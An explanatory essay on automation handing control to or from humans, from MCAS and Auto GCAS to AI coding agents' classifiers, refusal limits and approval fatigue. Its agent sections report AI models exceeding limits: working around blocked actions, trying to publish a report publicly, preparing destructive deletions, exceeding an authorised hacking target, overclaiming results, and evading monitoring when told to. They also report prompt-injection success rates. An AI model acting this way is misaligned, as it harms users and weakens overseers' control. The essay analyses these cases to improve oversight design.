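2. The pilot used switches on the control column to bring the nose back up.
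3. MCAS reset. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it compared the same false reading with its limit again.
4. It pushed the nose down again.

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

All three inferences failed. The aircraft was not close to a stall, pushing the nose down near the ground was dangerous, and MCAS had no test for whether the pilot was coping. Each time the captain raised the nose, he gave good evidence that he disagreed with the nose-down command, but MCAS was designed only to reset in response. A system that counted these corrections could have stopped after three or four, on the grounds that either the pilot or the sensor was badly wrong, and stayed off until someone found out which.

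Pilots could override MCAS by using two switches between the seats to cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer. But Boeing had not told them about MCAS, and its safety assessment assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air crew took longer, and that Indonesian investigators found the assumptions about pilots' responses incorrect.

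The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reached a similar view in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which examined how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. The false angle-of-attack reading had also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and height displays disagree, so the crew had to pick out one problem from several. The NTSB noted that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond but gave manufacturers no clear direction on the effect of multiple alerts.

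The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabilizer motor, but at their speed the force of the air made the stabilizer very hard to move with the hand wheel that remained. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override needs to let the person undo what the machine has done as well as stop it.

According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, the redesigned MCAS compares both sensors before acting, activates only once and never pushes harder than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone.

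Comparing two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it and the safe response to a disagreement is for MCAS to do nothing. An automatic landing system in fog has to identify the faulty sensor, because it must keep working after the disagreement.

### Waiting until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014, largely doesn't need to assess whether the pilot is coping. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, which drain blood from the brain. Others fly into the ground because they are distracted or can't tell which way is up.

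The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an automatic recovery, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until a crash is about to become unavoidable, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had blacked out over Arizona and was diving towards the ground.

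The engineers who designed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions third. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore acts only in about the last second and a half before recovery becomes impossible.

An automatic recovery system can identify pilots who need help more accurately by waiting, without any new sensor. Suppose 1,000 pilots dive towards a practice target and one of them has blacked out. Three seconds before the last safe moment to recover, 200 of the others might still be diving because they plan to pull up shortly. A system that acted then would interrupt 200 capable pilots to save one. If it waited until 1.5 seconds before that moment, it would interrupt perhaps only two. The system also does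 not need to detect whether a pilot is unconscious, distracted or confused, because the same manoeuvre saves the pilot in each case.

The drawback is a smaller margin for error. At 500 knots in a 45-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 300 feet every half-second. If the map is wrong or the pull-up is slightly weak, there is no time for a second attempt. Auto GCAS therefore checks the quality of its data and suspends itself when the data look unreliable, so that bad position data do not trigger a violent maneuver.

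| | Garmin Autoland | Original MCAS | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the trigger | Low cabin pressure, and no adequate response from the pilot | One angle-of-attack sensor | Position, predicted path and a terrain map, with checks on the data |
| When it acts | After an emergency descent and a wait for the pilot | Once the reading passes a limit, and again after the pilot opposes it | In roughly the last second and a half |
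| How long it keeps control | Until the aircraft has stopped on a runway | About ten seconds at a time, repeatedly | A few seconds |
| How the pilot can override it | One button on the control yoke | Opposing it with the trim switches, or cutting power to the motor | One switch on the control stick |

The Garmin column describes the system activating after a loss of pressure. The two other automatic triggers also involve checking whether the pilot responds. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that the system steadies the aircraft after erratic flying and takes over only if the pilot gives no input.

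Autoland has minutes to act, so it can wait for an objection before it takes control and accept one at any point afterwards. Auto GCAS has about a second, so the pilot can cancel a recovery but has little chance to judge it first. Weak evidence is the best reason to make an override easy, but MCAS acted on the weakest evidence of the three systems and had the most awkward override.

### Acting for a driver and stopping a driver

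Automation in cars can also take control when the driver fails to act, as in Inagaki and Sheridan's braking example, or does something dangerous, as in their lane-change example. In their probability model, automatic action was better than a warning in both cases, as long as the computer was usually right.

In driving-simulator experiments published in 2007 and 2008, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared a warning with automatic action in two situations, one where the driver failed to brake and one where the driver tried to change lanes. Automatic action prevented more accidents in both, because some drivers disregarded the warnings. Drivers readily accepted a car that braked for them, but did not fully accept one that prevented them from changing lanes.

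Inagaki and Sheridan explain this with two conjectures: people may accept a machine that does what they could not do or forgot to do, and they may resist one that forbids what they want to do. The experiments cannot confirm this explanation because braking and lane-changing differ in other ways too. For example, the computer must judge the driver's intention to block a lane change, and drivers may find that intrusive.

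The simulated computer also never made a mistake, so drivers' resistance to blocked lane changes was not a reaction to false interventions. Real cars sometimes intervene wrongly, and their drivers might object more strongly. Likewise, drivers who accepted automatic braking in the simulator might feel differently after their own car had braked hard for a shadow.

The blocked lane change was an example of hard protection, which drivers cannot override. Soft protection, such as a stiffened steering wheel, still lets them act. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, even though it may prevent fewer errors.

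Whether soft or hard protection is safer depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose a car resists 1,000 lane changes. With soft protection, drivers override the car in one-fifth of the cases where the lane change is dangerous, and they collide each time. In 5% of the cases where the car is wrong to resist, the driver is swerving to avoid something in the road. Soft protection lets all of these drivers change lanes, but hard protection makes them hit the obstacle.

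| | Dangerous lane changes | Mistaken interventions | Collisions with soft protection | Collisions with hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sensors | 900 | 100 | 180 | 5 |
| Dirty sensors | 20 | 980 | 4 | 49 |

Letting drivers override the car causes far more collisions than it prevents when the sensors are good, but prevents more than it causes when they are dirty. A car could therefore switch from hard to soft protection when it detects that its sensors are getting worse, which would give drivers more control when the car is least reliable. If the car cannot detect the deterioration, it has to use the same protection all the time. With these numbers, soft protection then leads to fewer collisions than hard protection only if the sensors are dirty in more than about 80% of the lane changes that the car resists.

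Whether to announce an intervention is a separate choice. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if a car silently stiffens its steering, a driver who does not intend to change lanes will not notice or be annoyed. Silence does little harm there because a driver who does try to change lanes can feel the resistance and push through it. MCAS also acted without an announcement, but this kept pilots from recognising what they were fighting.

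### Will people rely on it too much?

Regulators have sometimes weakened automatic systems so that people would not depend on them. Inagaki describes how Japanese authorities allowed early automatic brakes to reduce the damage from a collision but not to prevent the collision, because they feared that drivers would stop paying attention.

Inagaki doubts that this fear applies to emergency brakes. A driver who relies on cruise control gains something useful, such as a chance to relax or look for a turning. Emergency brakes act for only a few seconds, too briefly for the driver to do anything else, and the driver could not step in if they performed badly. He concludes that few people would risk their lives by relying on such a system when they gain nothing from doing so.

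His argument is weaker over a whole journey, because a driver who expects the car to catch any mistake can glance at a phone for an hour, not just for the few seconds of braking. It also does not apply to Garmin Autoland, which can fly for 20 minutes or more and saves the pilot a lot of work, so relying on it has an obvious benefit. But 20 minutes is also ample time to notice a problem and take over. Joe Casey's worry about pilots who press buttons instead of flying is therefore more plausible for Autoland than for Auto GCAS.

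### Must a person always have the final say?

The traditional argument for final human authority has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for what the system does.
2. A person can be responsible only for what they have the authority to decide.
3. A person must therefore always be able to decide what the system does.

US aviation law makes the pilot in command both directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation.

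The first premise is true in that a machine cannot answer for an accident. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation automation, told The Air Current that only a person or an organisation made up of people can be accountable. But this does not settle which person. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) says Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash, and the first it quotes is that MCAS relied on a single sensor. The people who made that choice had authority over something the crew could not change in flight. The premise supports human authority somewhere in the system, but not necessarily at the controls at the last second.

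People also get blamed for what machines did. The Air Current judged that if the Colorado landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have been faulted for using Autoland, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. If operators get blamed however little control they had, blame is no evidence that they could have decided otherwise, so the premise has to be about who is fairly responsible.

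Inagaki and Sheridan reply mainly to the second premise. They accept that authority and responsibility belong together, but argue that authority is useless when the person has too little time to exercise it. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to brake and a collision is one second away, reserving the decision for the driver protects nobody and only determines who is blamed afterwards. They consider it unwise to hold a person responsible in such a case just because that person nominally had full authority.

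The second premise is consistent with this reply and may even be supported by it, since a driver who could not have decided is not responsible for the outcome. But the conclusion no longer follows, because "always" would include moments when no person can decide anything, and a machine that acts in those moments takes away no real authority.

People can also exercise authority in advance. An air force that installs Auto GCAS, and a pilot who flies with it switched on, have decided that it should act when a crash is about a second away. This resembles a patient's consent to surgery, which lets the surgeon act while the patient is unconscious. But an advance decision covers only the situations people foresaw. Nobody consented to MCAS acting on a broken vane, and pilots could not have consented to a system they had not heard of.

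A better argument for an override than responsibility is that machines sometimes act on false information, and a person with other evidence can correct them. This argument is strongest when the trigger is unreliable and the person has independent information and time to use it. The Lion Air crew, for example, could see from other instruments that the aircraft was descending, and they had several minutes to respond. The argument is weakest when the pilot has blacked out and the aircraft is a second from hitting the ground.

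Designers who want to keep a person accountable therefore have to give that person more than a button. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for all phases of flight, said his company asks what information or capability a person needs before anyone can hold them accountable. The Colorado crew would have needed, among other things, a radio and a manual that mentioned the missing go-around.

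### What the law requires

Road law began from the traditional argument. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires drivers to have their vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan observed that if this means the human must always be in control, automatic braking is not allowed, because the machine chooses and carries out the action.

Later amendments removed most of the conflict. One, in force since 2016, accepts systems that meet international technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off. Another, in force since 2022, allows automated cars to operate without a person continuously driving. EU law goes further by requiring automatic emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping in new cars, but drivers must be able to override both. Emergency lane-keeping in the EU therefore has to use soft protection.

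The EU's AI Act sets a more general rule. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
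- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action or to have control at every moment. It also sets no minimum time for a person to respond, although oversight that leaves someone half a second to object would be hard to call effective. The stop button also depends on the system having a safe state to stop in. A system that controls something like an anesthetic would need a fallback that keeps the drug flowing when the system halts.

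These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains. The Act leaves those to industry-specific laws, and requires legislators to take its oversight rules into account when they write new laws for those industries.

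## AI agents: when to return control and when not to

An AI agent reorganising a company's files can usually pause between steps, while an anesthesia controller cannot. But a pause helps only if somebody notices it and responds sensibly. The user may be asleep or may click "approve" without reading, and the agent may not have detected the problem at all.

### What worse conditions mean for an agent

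When something goes wrong, an agent can continue, ask a question, stop, undo its recent steps, or pass the decision to an *automatic safeguard*, a separate program that can block its actions. The agent keeps the task when it asks a question, but stopping becomes a handoff when a person takes over the work.

| What has got worse | Example | Usual best response | When another response is better |
|---|---|---|---|
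| Instructions are unclear | "Delete the old files", without a date | Ask | Continue on a stated assumption if the user can easily change the result |
| A tool fails | A testing program stops responding | Continue with work that does not need it | Stop if the tool was the only check on the next step |
| The task is unfamiliar | The code is in an obsolete language | Continue on a copy, where mistakes do little harm | Ask or hand over if the agent has no way to test the result |
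| An input is suspicious | A web page tells the agent to email a password | Ignore it and let a safeguard check the next actions | Stop and undo if the agent has already obeyed |
| A permission is blocked | A safeguard refuses an upload | Find a safer way to do the task | Ask if every way needs the same permission |
| A step is irreversible | The agent is about to delete the only copy | Ask and wait | Continue if the user explicitly ordered that step |
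| The user is absent | Nobody answers for an hour | Continue with work that does not depend on the answer | Undo if waiting would leave a system half-changed |

Asking the user a question is most useful when they know something the agent cannot find out. For example, only the user knows which files they meant by "old". They may know less than the agent about why a testing program crashed, so asking about the crash could delay the work by an hour without giving the agent any new information.

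Suspicious inputs can impair an agent's judgement. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will follow them. An agent that has already followed them is a poor judge of whether to stop, just as a second autopilot is a poor backup if it follows the same faulty radio beam. A safeguard that compares each action with the user's original request is more likely to catch the problem.

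A failed tool can also lead an agent to do something worse than the failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which Claude, its AI model, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A safeguard blocked the attempt and prompted the user. Stopping after the first failure would only have caused a delay. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its agents had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

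### How agents return control today

Coding agents have the most detailed published rules for involving a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users therefore could not start a large task and walk away. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a *sandbox*, where the operating system restricts what it can do. A separate approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask before acting, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

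Both companies now offer an automatic reviewer in place of most approval prompts. Claude Code's *auto mode* became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It uses a *classifier*, a model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked. Codex's version, *Auto-review*, uses a second agent to judge requests to act outside the sandbox.

A refusal does not immediately return control to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* prohibits Codex from pursuing the same result through a workaround. Codex may continue only if it has a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask. In both products, repeated refusals end the agent's independent work.

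| | Refusals in a row | Refusals overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in a session | The user has to approve actions by hand |
| Codex | 3 | 10 among the last 50 | Codex's current turn ends |

A similar count could have stopped the original MCAS. But a count does not measure how serious each refusal is, so an attempt to erase a disk counts the same as an attempt to open an unfamiliar website. It can also miss refusals that are regular but spread out. An agent that is refused once in every six requests would never reach either of Codex's limits, although it would eventually reach Claude Code's limit of 20.

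Users can make some decisions in advance. Anthropic lets them write rules that always block an action or always require the agent to ask first, and these rules apply before the classifier. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

An agent can also ask for information without stopping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model, released in September 2026, that can ask a question in Codex and continue work that does not depend on the answer. If nobody replies, the model makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

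OpenAI also runs a monitor that can pause a task it flags as potentially unauthorised. ChatGPT and Codex may then ask the user to review the action. If another company's software is using the model directly, the task stops. That difference makes sense because there may be nobody watching when one program calls another.

### How often agents pause and people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives detailed figures on how people supervise agents. The company analysed Claude Code sessions and nearly a million *tool calls*, such as running a program or sending a message, made by agents its customers had built.

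In Claude Code, a *turn* lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted more on harder tasks, but their interruptions rose less steeply than the agent's questions. Experience changed how people supervised:

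| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action run without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

These two trends are compatible, because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. New users start with approval prompts on, so part of the change in approvals comes from people changing their settings.

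Claude Code and its users stopped work for different reasons. Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to get missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval (11%). People interrupted mainly to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have come when the agent should have asked but did not.

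Among customers' agents, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. People were therefore least involved where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still a lot for a long task. If such actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 500 tool calls would take four.

Claude classified the data, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. The figures also cover only one company's models, used mostly for software.

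According to newer figures from Anthropic, by August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Can an agent recognise its own degradation?

An agent needs both calibration and discrimination to ask for help at the right moments. *Calibration* means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Discrimination* means that it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* draws on research about human self-knowledge to make this distinction.

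Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and gets ten wrong. If it reports 90% confidence in every step, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which steps to check. Another agent reports 50% confidence in 20 steps, ten of which are wrong, and 100% in the other 80. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a person who checks those 20 steps will find every error.

The rise in questions on complex tasks is weak evidence that an agent can tell when it needs to ask. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 2% of simple tasks and asks a question on 4% of them, while on complex tasks it makes a serious mistake on 20% and asks on 9%. It asks more than twice as often on complex tasks, but even if every question prevented a mistake, more than half the mistakes on those tasks would remain. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

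*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) tested self-knowledge more directly by asking leading models to estimate their own capabilities. Recent models guessed too low, and Anthropic's strongest public model gave a similar estimate to the much smaller Haiku 5.5. The estimates barely changed when the models had free access to the web and to coding tools, which they could have used to test themselves. This was a quick experiment on general ability, but it suggests that an agent's general opinion of its own competence is a poor basis for deciding when to hand over control. An agent that misjudges its overall ability can still detect specific failures, such as a crashed program.

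*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models work that its staff normally do. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A clinician makes the same kind of mistake by reading the signal from a loose electrode as a sign that the patient is waking. An agent that mistakes a fault in its own setup for a finding has no reason to ask for help.

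Agents' finished work often needs correcting too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models did Epoch's real tasks to the standard Epoch sets for employees. An agent may miss such shortcomings because AI models can be biased towards their own output when grading it. Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

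An agent's ability to judge its own results matters for handoffs because "continue if the result looks good" is a natural rule for it to follow. Suppose an agent accepts 95% of its good results but also 70% of its bad ones. If 30 results in 100 are bad, it will keep 21 of the bad ones and ask about only nine. A reviewer built on the same model might misjudge many of the same results.

Designers can rely more on handoff triggers that do not depend on the agent's confidence, such as a failed test, three refusals in a row or a fifth attempt at the same command. These triggers would not have caught the mistaken text limit, because the experiment ran to completion, but a separate check on the share of blank answers could have.

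Recognising a problem also does not guarantee that the agent will stop. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible hacking exercise would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the usual safeguards, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI wrote the test and trained the model, so other impossible tasks might produce different results. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that training can affect what an agent does when it gets stuck.

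### When people approve without reading

An agent that stops at the right moment still needs a person who will examine the problem. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the prompt did no harm.

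The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to work out how often both were right:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because some commands that get past the classifier also look harmless to people.

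Testers also became less attentive, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is *approval fatigue*, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading new ones.

The study probably understates how carefully people protect their own work, since the testers had no projects or customers at risk. It also reported no false-alarm rate for the classifier on ordinary commands, which matters because a useless program that refused everything would have blocked all 1,053 dangerous commands. Other evidence suggests that false alarms are tolerable. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal.

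Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

When people get too many permission prompts, they weaken the checks. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command that began with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, that rule removes most of the protection.

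Even an alert person may lack the information to decide. Suppose an agent has worked for two hours and asks permission to run a script that changes 40 files. The user has been in a meeting since the agent started and sees one line of text. A proper review would mean reading the script and finding out why the agent wrote it, which the user is poorly prepared to do in ten seconds.

Running sessions in parallel makes this worse, because requests can pile up, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run side by side.

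Users might pay more attention to an agent's questions if it asked fewer of them. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them inside its sandbox, where it needed no approval. Auto-review examined the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts.

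What an agent asks may matter as well as how often it asks. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejected a plan because they preferred another approach. The gap shows that people often disagree with an agent when they can judge a whole approach, but it doesn't measure how well they detect danger. An agent that stops should therefore explain what failed, what it has already changed and what will happen if nobody replies, much as the FDA recommends for an anesthesia controller that hands over control.

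### Automatic fallbacks

Some failures do too much harm before anyone can read a question. If the harm builds up steadily,

harm before the stop = harm per minute × minutes until something stops it.

Suppose a faulty agent rents cloud computers at $200 a minute. The loss is at most $6,000 if an engineer stops it within 30 minutes, but reaches $96,000 if nobody sees the message for eight hours. A *spending limit* of $1,000 would stop the agent after five minutes, saving $95,000 in the eight-hour case. Even if the limit also interrupted nine legitimate jobs for every faulty one, those interruptions would cost only $4,500 at $500 each.

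A *rollback* restores an earlier saved version of a file or database. A *circuit breaker* cuts off an agent when a measurement, such as the number of errors in a minute, passes a limit. The rules on repeated refusals in Claude Code and Codex are circuit breakers. Fallbacks like these work at night and are not affected by fatigue.

In another incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across roughly 2,000 groups of running software and prepared deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs that used hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person watching the screen might have read the first few lines in time, but the commands would probably have run too fast for them to stop the rest.

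The main objection to automatic fallbacks is that most of them can only stop the agent or undo its work, and neither is always right. A spending limit may cut off an agent that is adding computers because a hospital's website is overloaded. A rollback to midnight removes the agent's mistakes along with every order customers have placed since, and it cannot unsend an email. Stopping a robot can do harm if it is balancing or carrying a load, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, points out. Stopping a software agent can also do harm, for example if it has charged a customer but not yet recorded the order.

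Automatic reviewers partly answer this objection because they consider what the user asked for. Auto-review can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested, while a spending limit cannot take such a request into account. But these reviewers can also misjudge. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review denied about 90% of artificial cases in which an overeager agent did something harmful, such as deleting data or weakening security. Attackers also found ways to mislead it. Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it cannot catch harm that the agent does inside.

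How much a reviewer adds depends on the agent. A testing company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic.

| | Successful attacks without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Claude models resisted nearly all attacks without it. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and both companies have since released newer models. The attack designers had refined their attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks refined against the tested models might succeed more often.

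Limits and reviewers work best together. A reviewer can judge whether renting 50 computers fits the task, and a spending limit caps the loss if the reviewer is wrong. A person still has to choose what to do next, but has more time to decide.

### A database migration at two in the morning

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its records to a new database overnight. The agent still has to copy the remaining records, switch the shop's website to the new database and delete the old one. It tries each step first in a *test environment*, a copy of the system that customers do not use. At 2 am the test environment fails. The database's owner is asleep, but an engineer is on call.

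Such migrations are still hard for agents. On OpenAI's internal database migration tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9%, the highest of the four models with published scores. Without the test environment, the agent loses its main way to find its mistakes.

In this invented case, an untested step goes wrong 10% of the time. Waking the engineer costs $300 and lowers the risk to 2%, because the engineer can repair the test environment. Postponing the copying or the switch until the following night also lowers the risk to 2%, but costs $1,000. Nobody needs the deletion soon. Keeping the old database for a month costs $100 and lowers the risk to 0.1%, because any missing records should have come to light by then.

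The expected cost of each option is its fixed cost plus the risk of an error multiplied by what the error would cost.

| Step | Cost of an error | Continue | Wake the engineer | Postpone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | $200 | **$20** | $304 | $1,004 |
| Switch the website | $20,000 | $2,000 | **$700** | $1,400 |
| Delete the old database | $500,000 | $50,000 | $10,300 | **$600** |

The agent should continue copying because it can delete a bad copy and start again. It should wake the engineer before switching the website, and leave the deletion for next month. A single rule for the whole task, such as "stop if testing fails", would be wrong for at least one step.

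The agent can also reduce the delay by asking while it works. If the copying takes another hour, the agent can message the engineer at once and keep copying, so an answer after 20 minutes delays nothing. If no answer comes, the agent should not treat silence as permission, since that would make asking pointless. It should postpone the switch, which at $1,400 is still cheaper than continuing.

An automatic fallback can make continuing better than waking the engineer if it catches enough of the bad switches. Suppose the website can return to the old database by itself when too many customers get error messages, and this cuts the cost of a bad switch from $20,000 to $2,000. Continuing now has an expected cost of $200, less than the $340 for waking the engineer. But some bad switches produce no error messages, such as one that makes the website charge the wrong prices. If half of bad switches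 are of this kind and still cost $20,000, the average bad switch costs $11,000. Continuing then has an expected cost of $1,100 and waking the engineer $520, so the agent should wake the engineer.

Suppose instead that the test environment fails while the agent is halfway through the switch, with some orders going to each database. Stopping there could do more damage every minute. The agent should send all orders back to the old database, copy over any orders that only the new one received, and then wake the engineer. It can do this only if its design allows more than continuing or stopping.

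### Should better models get more of the hard cases?

The first argument for giving agents more hard decisions is that they are improving much faster than the people to whom they return control. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Between the test's release and the July 2026 update, the share of projects that the best agent completed at least as well as a professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8%.

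Early use at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. More powerful models also make better safeguards. Trębacz and colleagues found that they were better at detecting risks and at working out what the user intended.

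Better average performance does not show which cases an agent will still get wrong. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Owen and Bye answered the title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If an agent's own report is unreliable, somebody has to check its work before giving the agent more.

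Those checks are getting harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

People can also become less alert to failures when failures are rarer, much as the operators Bainbridge describes lose practice when their machines improve. A better model may still be safer, but by less than one would expect from its lower failure rate.

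A decision can be hard for different reasons, though both sides tend to treat "hard" as a single quantity. Finding out why a test environment failed is a technical problem, and control over it should move to the machine once tests on similar failures show that the machine does better. Other decisions are hard because the agent lacks permission or does not know what the user wants. When Claude Code stopped itself, 58% of the stops were to offer a choice, request access or get approval. Greater ability could make some of those stops unnecessary, for instance by letting the agent predict which approach the user would choose, but it does not entitle the agent to credentials that the user has withheld.

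Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its study found that people are poor at reviewing individual commands. The advice is easier to follow if people make the important decisions before the work begins. The shop's owner could decide in the afternoon, with time to think, that the agent may repair the test environment by itself but may not delete the old database for a month.

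## How to verify that control passes the right way

Testers could confirm that the shop's agent always calls the engineer within ten seconds of a failure and still not know whether calling was better than letting the agent carry on. To judge that, they would need to know what the agent would have done without the call, which nobody can observe once the engineer has taken over.

### Four claims about a handoff

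A handoff is safe and worthwhile only if four claims are true.

| Claim | What has to be true | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The trigger detects the degradation in time | A track circuit misses a stationary train, so nothing stops the next one |
| Direction | The receiver does better than the giver would have done by keeping control | A car hands over to its driver in rain that the car handles better |
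| Transfer | The change of control does no harm in itself | An autopilot disconnects and the nose pitches up before the pilot is ready |
| Sole control | Exactly one party has control at every moment | A car stops steering while its driver believes that it still is |

Systems that share control on purpose need a different version of sole control, in which both parties know how much each is contributing.

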